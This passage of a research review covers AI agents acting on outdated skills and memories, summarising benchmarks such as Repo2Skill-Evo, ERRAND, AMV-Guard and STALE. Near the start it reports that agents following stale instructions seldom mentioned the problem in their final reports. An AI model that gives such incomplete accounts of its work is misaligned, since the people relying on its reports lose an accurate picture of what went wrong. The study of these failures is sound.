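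Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls per task with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. When the line was deleted, it again needed 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues found no clear difference in effort in the other cases. Of the 133 runs in which an agent followed a stale line, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned the problem. No agent corrected the file, so each later session that needs the tests would waste about the same effort.

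The harm was small because the agent could see that the folder was missing and search for the new one. It is greater when the software accepts an outdated request. In one version of Xu and colleagues' experiment, the agent saved its earlier work as a skill made up of a script and a note. In 92 percent of cases, the note recorded the field or value from the old version of the tool. Agents that kept their experience in notes or skills succeeded 20 to 30 percentage points less often when that experience was out of date than when it was valid.

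A skill can also be out of date because it lacks a rule, which seems to do less harm than having a wrong one. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared old and new versions of real skills on 80 tasks, each requiring a rule that maintainers added after the old version. Four agents took the required action in 32 to 49 percent of runs with only the skill's name and description, 42 to 62 percent with the old version, and 58 to 81 percent with the new one. Each agent did at least as well with the old version as with no instructions, whereas Wu and colleagues' agent did worse with old recordings than with none.

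A monitor like SkillGuard can prevent only some of the harm skills cause. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines 125 failures on tasks that the same agent had completed without the skill or with a different one. Thirteen came from a mismatch with the software environment, the kind of problem a contract describes. Another 86 came from skills that looked relevant but led the agent to do part of the task wrong or skip it. These skills weren't chosen for their age, so the proportions might differ among stale ones.

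### Repo2Skill-Evo: from one release to the next

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Lulla and colleagues (2026) found that edits to keep a skill compatible with its surroundings were the least common type, affecting about a quarter of the skills they analysed. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, calls for tools that detect relevant changes in a project and adapt its skills automatically.

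*Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) tests how well agents can do this. Its benchmark covers 105 updates to 57 public code projects, mostly AI software. For each update, two language models each wrote a set of skills from the older release, recording which file or function supported each claim. Software checked that these files and functions existed. An expert then chose the better set, corrected it and checked it against the code.

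These skills were useful for the release they described. On one task in each of ten projects, GPT-5.4 scored an average of 5.9 out of 10 with neither the skills nor the source code, 8.7 with the skills alone and 8.6 with the source code alone. It used about 52,000 tokens with the skills, compared with 273,000 with the source code.

An agent then received the old skills and the official patch, here a list of every line of code that differs between the two releases. It had 50 turns to correct the skills without changing anything still valid. When the web framework Flask moved from version 2.2.5 to 2.3.0, for example, it dropped a setting that told an application whether it was running in development or production. One skill referred to that setting in a table, in its instructions and in a script, so the agent had to find and change all three.

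People checked the old skills line by line and marked those that the patch showed to be wrong, with a median of 92 stale lines per update. If G is the set of stale lines and R the set of old lines that the agent changed or deleted, the score is

F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

If 92 lines are stale and an agent changes 100 lines, 60 of them stale, it scores 120/192, or about 63 percent. It loses points for stale lines it misses and for lines it changes that aren't stale.

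| Model | Score (F₁) | Affected files found | Lines changed per stale line | Changed lines that were not stale | Runs that reached the turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 95% | 1.01 | 24% | 2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 95% | 1.01 | 28% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 93% | 2.84 | 44% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 74% | 0.60 | 29% | 47% |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 53% | 0.42 | 26% | 15% |
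| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 51% | 0.30 | 23% | 69% |

The three weakest models mostly changed too little. MiniMax-M2.5 missed about half of the affected files and left every old line unchanged in a fifth of its runs. Most of what it changed was stale, but it changed or removed only 23 percent of the stale lines. Newer models may do better than those tested.

GPT-5.4, by contrast, found nearly all the affected files and changed or removed about three quarters of the stale lines, but it also changed many lines that weren't stale. Two language models judged the finished skills and gave GPT-5.4 the lowest marks for preserving valid guidance, partly because 26 of its 315 results were malformed and scored zero.

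Duan and colleagues tested whether the agents only needed help finding what to change. For 20 of the hardest updates, they told the agents which skill files were affected. The average score rose from 32.8 to 45.0 percent, and the best model reached 62.3 percent. The agents still had to work out which statements in each file the patch had made wrong.

The score measures only what happened to the old text. An agent gets credit for changing a stale line even if the new line is also wrong, and it loses points for harmlessly rewording a valid one. The judges assessed the new text, but nobody tested whether the updated skills improved an agent's work. Duan and colleagues also left out updates that made no skill line stale, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a release makes skills stale.

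### Applications without a patch

Vendors of office software and phone apps seldom publish their code changes, and in their release notes they may write only that a page has improved. This matters because a patch can reveal a change that no screen shows, such as the new effect of the "Export" button.

The closest substitute is the accessibility-tree comparison that REBASE uses for repairs, which shows a button's new label but usually not its new effect. It also requires access to both releases, and the old version of a web portal may disappear overnight.

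When nobody has listed the changes, SkillGuard can check contracts against public evidence, such as package registries and whether web addresses still work. In a scan of 49 real skills, it flagged 14, including 12 of the 22 (55 percent) that people had already identified as stale. Reviewers later decided that the other two were stale as well, because one had a broken link and the other linked to a documentation page that had moved. The moved page is a doubtful case, since Fan and colleagues themselves say that such a redirect may be harmless.

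No registry lists the buttons of an expense portal, so this mode would find even less there. Running the skill in a complete test environment found every stale case in DriftBench, but doing so for a portal requires a test account and a way to undo any claim the skill submits.

The distinction between operational and incidental details could transfer more easily. Suppose a written workflow says, "On the page with the blue banner, press Submit, then check that the claim appears under Submitted." The button and the status are operational, and the banner is incidental. A checker that used this distinction could ignore a new banner but stop if the status disappeared. It might also avoid some of the false alarms that REBASE and Stagehand raise after harmless changes. SkillGuard's tests included no screens, so this remains a proposal.

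Even when a vendor publishes useful notes, the agent has to receive them at the right moment. When Xu and colleagues put complete documentation in the task message, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 99 percent of runs. With the same text in the agent's general instructions or the tool's description, they succeeded in about 55 percent. When the documentation didn't explain the change, telling agents to read it made all of them search, but only 25 percent succeeded, about as many as without the instruction. A note saying "improved expense flow" would probably help just as little.

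A graphical skill may still be easier to update in one respect, because it can be short. Each set in Repo2Skill-Evo contains about 11 skills, often with scripts and reference files, and much of the difficulty was finding the affected text. A recorded skill for one expense portal may fit on a page. If the agent noticed that the old text was wrong, it could rewrite the skill from a successful run on the new version.

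Some office skills include steps that use commands or direct connections to a service instead of the screen, as Codex skills can. A monitor like SkillGuard could work for those steps much as it does for programming skills, if the service publishes changes to its interface.

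## Three studies of which memories to re-check before acting

If a vendor publishes no list of changes, an agent has to open the application to see whether a stored workflow still matches it. An agent with hundreds of workflows can't check them all before every task. Between August and October 2026, researchers published three studies of how to choose which memories to check. The studies tested stored facts and rules, such as a delivery address or a ban on discounts, not recorded click sequences. The reasoning still applies to stored workflows, because every workflow relies on facts that can change, such as "pressing Submit files the claim", but the measured gains may not transfer.

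### How doubt grows between checks

Suppose a portal updates every month, and each update has a one in five chance of breaking a given stored path. After three months the path is intact with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so an agent that last used it three months ago should give it about even odds of working. One in five is pessimistic. At 3.5 percent per release, the middle of the range in the app that Coppola and colleagues followed, the probability would be 0.965³ ≈ 0.90.

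Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, use a similar calculation but allow for changes that later reverse. If q is the probability that a stored fact is out of date, then after a time Δ without new evidence

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) e^(−κΔ)

Here κ = λ + μ, where λ is the rate at which correct facts become wrong and μ the rate at which wrong ones become correct again. Just after a successful check, q is close to 0. It then rises and levels off at q∞ = λ/κ. In the portal example, λ is about 0.22 per month. If wrong facts became correct again at half that rate, q after three months would be 42 percent instead of 49, and it would never exceed two thirds.

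Software changes sometimes reverse, for example when a company withdraws a trial layout. ERRAND therefore sets a doubtful item aside instead of deleting it. When Wu, Ding and Huang made the agent assume that changes never reverse, its success rate fell by 5.0 percentage points in a simulated world where some changes did.

A workflow usually rests on several facts, and one wrong fact makes it suspect. If the facts change independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…, where each q is the chance that one fact has changed. For four buttons that each have a 5 percent chance of having changed, this gives 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 percent. A redesign tends to change many buttons at once, so the true figure would be lower.

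### When a check is worth its price

Let ℓ be the loss from acting on an outdated memory and g the gain from using a correct one, both compared with doing the task without the memory. Wu, Ding and Huang value a check at

min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}

If the agent would otherwise use the memory, checking it helps only when it is out of date, which has probability q, and the check then saves ℓ. If the agent would otherwise ignore the memory, checking helps only when the memory is correct, which has probability 1 − q, and the check then gains g. The expected benefit of checking is the smaller of qℓ and (1 − q)g. It is zero when the agent already knows whether the memory is correct, and largest at q = g/(g + ℓ).

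Suppose an agent saves five minutes by following a stored path instead of reasoning from scratch, and checking the path takes one minute. The agent uses one such path to open a monthly report and another to send a payment. Opening the wrong report wastes 30 seconds, while tracing and recovering a wrong payment takes two hours.

After three months, the expected loss from replaying the report path unchecked is 0.49 × 30 ≈ 15 seconds. This is less than the time the check takes, so the agent should open the report without checking. For the payment, the expected loss is 0.49 × 2 hours, or about 59 minutes, so the agent should not replay the path unchecked.

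The check can save the five minutes of fresh reasoning with a probability of 0.51, so the expected saving is about 154 seconds. It doesn't save 59 minutes, because the agent could also avoid the loss by working out the payment afresh. The expected saving is still more than the minute the check takes. The table repeats the calculation for other ages.

| Months since the last check | Chance the path is intact | Value of a check before opening the report | Value of a check before the payment |
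|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 6 s | 240 s |
| 3 | 51% | 15 s | 154 s |
| 8 | 17% | 25 s | 50 s |

By the eighth month, the payment path is so likely to be broken that the agent should skip the one-minute check and reason from scratch.

More generally, if a check costs C and serves N uses, it isn't worth its price when

q < C/(ℓN) or 1 − q < C/(gN)

Wu, Ding and Huang call this range the deadband. For a single payment, it covers doubts below about 0.8 percent and above 80 percent. For opening the report once, it covers every level of doubt. If one check served ten openings, it would be worthwhile at a doubt of 20 percent or more, but only if the agent would otherwise repeat the mistake all ten times, because an agent that notices the wrong report at the first opening loses 30 seconds only once.

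In ERRAND, C is the number of actions a check takes multiplied by a weight per action. The weight rises while the agent is using up its budget for checks and falls when it has budget to spare, so the agent may postpone a check on a busy day that it would make on a quiet one.

The formula also assumes that a check will show whether a memory is still correct. An agent can't tell by looking at a payment page whether a button's effect has changed, and it can't make a trial payment because it can't undo one.

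### ERRAND in a changing world

Wu, Ding and Huang tested the method in a scripted world of places, paths and objects. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B received 26 facts at the start and then carried out delivery orders for 2,000 steps. Paths closed, and prices and access rules changed, all without notice. To check a fact, the agent had to travel to the relevant place, and it could use at most 12 actions per 100 steps on checks.

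Without any checks, the agent succeeded on 85.8 percent of the steps that relied on a fact that was still true, and on 6.3 percent of the steps that relied on a fact that had changed. The table shows the results over all relevant steps.

| How the agent maintained its facts | Success rate | Share of steps spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% | 0% |
| No checks, but the software hides every outdated fact | 53.8% | 0% |
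| Random checks | 60.8% | 10.6% |
| Checks on a fixed schedule | 61.4% | 10.8% |
| Check the most doubtful fact whenever the budget allows | 61.9% | 12.1% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% | 10.9% |
| Most doubtful fact first, with no limit on checks | 67.4% | 70.7% |
| ERRAND, with no limit on checks | 71.4% | 11.0% |

Hiding outdated facts from the agent helped little, even though it relied on perfect knowledge that no real system has, because the agent was left with no information about those places. Unlimited checking did worse than ERRAND because each check used up an action that could have gone toward deliveries. ERRAND's advantage depended most on good estimates of how doubtful a memory was. When it gave confirming and contradicting evidence the same weight, its success rate fell by 13.0 points.

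With ERRAND, the agent also learns from what it sees in passing. In one recorded case, an order depended on the type of fuse a bomb needed, which changed at step 641. The agent that always checked the most doubtful fact had looked at step 503, before the change, and its delivery failed at step 720. The ERRAND agent had not judged the check worthwhile, but at step 690 it visited the same place to check something else, saw the new fuse and later delivered the right one. Wu, Ding and Huang searched their records for a pair of runs with these outcomes, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how often it works. Similarly, an office agent filing a taxi claim sees the portal's current menu and could revise its trust in every workflow that starts from that menu.

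A test in a second simulated world compared ERRAND with a common alternative, in which the agent re-checks facts on a schedule based on published estimates of how long they last. When the world changed slowly, the schedule did nearly as well as ERRAND, with 68.3 percent against 69.7. When it changed ten times as fast, the schedule fell to 46.7 percent and ERRAND only to 67.5. Stagehand's 48-hour expiry and Unbrowse's six-hourly tests also follow schedules, and they should work as long as websites change at about the expected pace.

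With a four-billion-parameter model, ERRAND's lead over checking the most doubtful fact shrank from 10.0 to 2.1 points. Each item in these tests was a single fact that one visit could confirm. A recorded workflow is harder to confirm because its steps must also be in the right order and have the right effects.

### Two checks for six memories

ERRAND uses arithmetic to choose which memories to re-check, without calling a model. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) let the models choose, and they usually chose badly.

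In the main scenario, the agent plans growth experiments for a software company and inherits six one-line memories from earlier analysts. According to one, a discount brought in new accounts but hurt renewals and should not be repeated. A longer analysis has since found that the loss of customers was a calculation error and approved discounts as a response to price competition, but nobody has updated the memory. The agent may look up the source records of two memories. If it picks the one about discounts, the archive returns the old record with the correction beneath it. Three days later, a competitor cuts its prices again, and the agent must choose one of five actions.

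The agents looked up the discount record in 20.1 percent of cases in the first run and 23.1 percent in a second run with new wording. Picking two memories at random would have included it 33.3 percent of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the warning from the memory, agents looked up the record in 66.9 and 72.9 percent of cases. The agents seem to have treated the warning as settled and used their checks on the plans they already favoured. In the example episode that Nakayashiki prints in full, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to send activation messages and looked up the memories on messaging and onboarding.

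As a result, agents followed the outdated rule in 77.3 percent of cases in the first run and 74.7 percent in both the second run and a purchasing scenario about a supplier with a poor delivery record. Nakayashiki then kept the budget at two but replaced one of the agent's choices with the critical record. The table shows how many decisions agreed with the current record.

| Run | Agent chose both checks | One check moved to the critical record | Gain in percentage points |
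|---|---|---|---|
| Discount scenario | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 74.0 |
| Discount scenario, new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 72.7 |
| Purchasing scenario | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 61.3 |
| Purchasing scenario, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 | 73.3 |

The text in the first purchasing run mistakenly gave the agent three days before the supply contract expired, although the recommended supplier needed six weeks to start. Most agents that saw the correction and still refused the supplier reasonably cited the deadline. When Nakayashiki fixed the text and repeated the run, the gain rose to 73.3 points.

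The models had little trouble using the correction once they saw it. In the first run, all 32 agents that looked up the discount record on their own made the decision it supported. These runs used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and ten other models showed a gain of 62.0 points.

Moving the check required knowing which memory was out of date, so the gains show how much good choices can help but don't provide a way to make them. The agents' choices were not unreasonable in general, since they decided correctly in 149 of 150 cases without moving a check when the warning was still true. The experiment didn't measure how often such warnings go out of date in practice.

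Nakayashiki also tried remedies that don't require knowing the answer. Agents with a larger budget reached the critical record more often, in 17.0 percent of cases with two checks, 41.7 percent with three and 88.7 percent with four. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory did not clearly help. Three of the six memories had newer records, and the dates didn't show which change mattered.

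A one-sentence instruction worked much better. It told agents choosing what to re-check to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the possible actions. In a store with three such memories, one of them out of date, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. Picking two of the three at random would have included the outdated one only two times in three, so the instruction did more than narrow the choice to those three. But the outdated limit applied to the most tempting action in the scenario, and the instruction might work less well when it applies to a less tempting one.

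Outdated warnings are a particular problem for stored workflows because nothing on the screen shows that they are outdated. Suppose a skill includes a warning not to use the expense portal's bulk upload because it loses receipts, and an update then fixes the fault. The agent keeps entering receipts one at a time. Every button is in its recorded position and every claim succeeds, so checks before and after acting find nothing wrong.

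### Letting the planned action decide

Nakayashiki's instruction worked by pointing agents to memories relevant to what they might do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the action. In its example, an agent has a 60-day-old delivery address with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but before sending something valuable it should confirm the address, and decline if it can't. The memory is the same each time, so a score based only on its age and source can't distinguish between the cases.

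They distinguish three groups of memories, each a subset of the one before. Relevant memories relate to the task, and an ordinary search returns them. Action-supporting memories are those the planned action relies on. Critical memories are those whose errors would materially change the loss, and the agent should focus its checks on these.

Suppose the address has a 28 percent chance of being wrong. Declining costs $10 in delay, and a check costs $1 and is right nine times in ten. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

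| Loss if the address is wrong | Send without checking | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.40 | $2.40 | $10 | Send |
| $100 | $28 | $7.04 | $10 | Check |
| $1,000 | $280 | $11 | $10 | Decline |

With these figures, checking is best for losses between about $17 and $206. Above that, even a confirming check leaves a 4 percent chance that the address is wrong, which is too high a risk for a valuable parcel, so the agent should decline without paying for the check. If the check were always right, it would remain the best choice however large the loss, at an expected cost of $3.80.

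This matters for payments made through a stored workflow, because no check before the click is fully reliable. The larger the payment, the stronger the case for having a person complete the last step.

The example also shows why a check is useful only if its result can change the decision. The check confirms the address 67.6 percent of the time, leaving a 4.1 percent risk, and contradicts it 32.4 percent of the time, leaving a 77.8 percent risk. The average risk is still 28 percent, so an agent that would send the parcel whatever the result gains nothing from the dollar it spends on the check.

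Wang, Wang and colleagues built this rule into AMV-Guard, a program that runs between an agent's planning and its execution. When the agent proposes an action with outside effects, a language model and a set of rules list the facts the action depends on. AMV-Guard estimates how likely each fact is to be wrong, runs the most valuable check, and recalculates after every result. When no remaining check is worth running, it either lets the action through or declines it. If a check shows that a required fact is wrong, the agent has to plan again.

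They tested it on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. Before the agent acted, they changed some of the facts behind its memory. In the table, a harmful action is one the program should not have let through, and coverage is the share of cases in which the agent carried out an approved action.

| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Coverage |
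|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Choose all checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard spent 33.9 percent less on checks than the policy that chose them in advance, and never blocked a safe action. The policy that checked everything still let harmful actions through, probably because some of the simulated checks were unreliable and it did not weigh the remaining risk. Counting all errors, 7.0 percent of AMV-Guard's runs ended in harm, largely because the agent had planned the wrong action, and checking its memory can't correct a misunderstood request.

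In a separate test, Wang, Wang and colleagues kept the memory and the action fixed and varied only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked 0 percent of cases at a low loss, 15.8 percent at a medium loss and 62.8 percent at a high loss. It let through no harmful actions at the high loss, but 64.2 percent of cases at the medium loss ended in one, because the assigned loss was too small to justify a check. Whoever sets the loss therefore decides which mistakes the agent will make. For an expense portal, someone would have to assign a loss to a duplicate claim.

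The results were weaker on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, where the researchers transferred only the decision rule. AMV-Guard spent 21.3 percent less on checks than the policy that chose them in advance, but it completed 28.0 percent of tasks, while that policy completed 30.5 percent. An agent that never checked completed 35.5 percent but had about twice as many harmful runs. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the two checking policies could be due to chance.

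AMV-Guard can check only the facts it has listed. It let harmful actions through in 15.2 percent of cases on a type of application it had not seen before. Recorded clicks may be even harder to check, because a recording contains "press Submit" but not the assumption that pressing Submit completes the claim. A written skill that states the expected result gives such a program more to check.

### Whether models notice by themselves

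An agent that trusts its memory completely has no reason to check it, even after seeing evidence that something changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such evidence. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios in which a user mentions a fact and later implies that it is out of date. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The conversations are up to 150,000 tokens long and mostly about other things.

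Each scenario comes with three requests. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third, such as a request for a commuting plan, mentions neither fact, but a good answer depends on the new one.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 percent of the requests correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7 percent. Both date from early 2026, and newer models may do better. The table compares Gemini with CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built around the much weaker GPT-4o mini. "Direct" means the new statement concerns the same fact, such as a move to another city. "Indirect" means the old fact is out of date only as a consequence of the new statement, as with the broken leg.

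| Request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | CUPMem, direct | CUPMem, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Depends on the new fact without mentioning it | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but it often went along with requests that assumed the fact was still current. Requests to repeat a workflow nearly always assume that the workflow still works. If asked to "file my taxi claim the usual way", an agent that had seen the new review page during another task might still follow the old steps.

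A memory system can store a new fact and still return the outdated one. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the related old entry in 60.5 percent of cases, but marked only 3.3 percent of those entries for an update. Otherwise, both versions stayed in the store. In *StaleBench* (2026), a search that ranked entries by similarity to the question returned the outdated version 53 percent of the time, because both versions match the question about equally well. Graphiti, another memory system, marks old facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but its default search ignores the mark.

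A larger model may not solve the problem either. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) found that increasing model size affects reliance on outdated memories one way in smaller models and the opposite way in larger ones.

CUPMem deals with the conflict when new information arrives. A model looks for old entries that the information could affect, including those on other subjects, and decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one, or to mark the current state as unknown. Later answers use only the entries that remain. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. For stored workflows, the equivalent would be to mark the mileage and hotel claims as doubtful as soon as the taxi claim encounters a new review page. But CUPMem was much better at rejecting old assumptions than at using new facts unprompted, so an agent built this way might stop trusting its old workflow and still fail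 to account for the review page.
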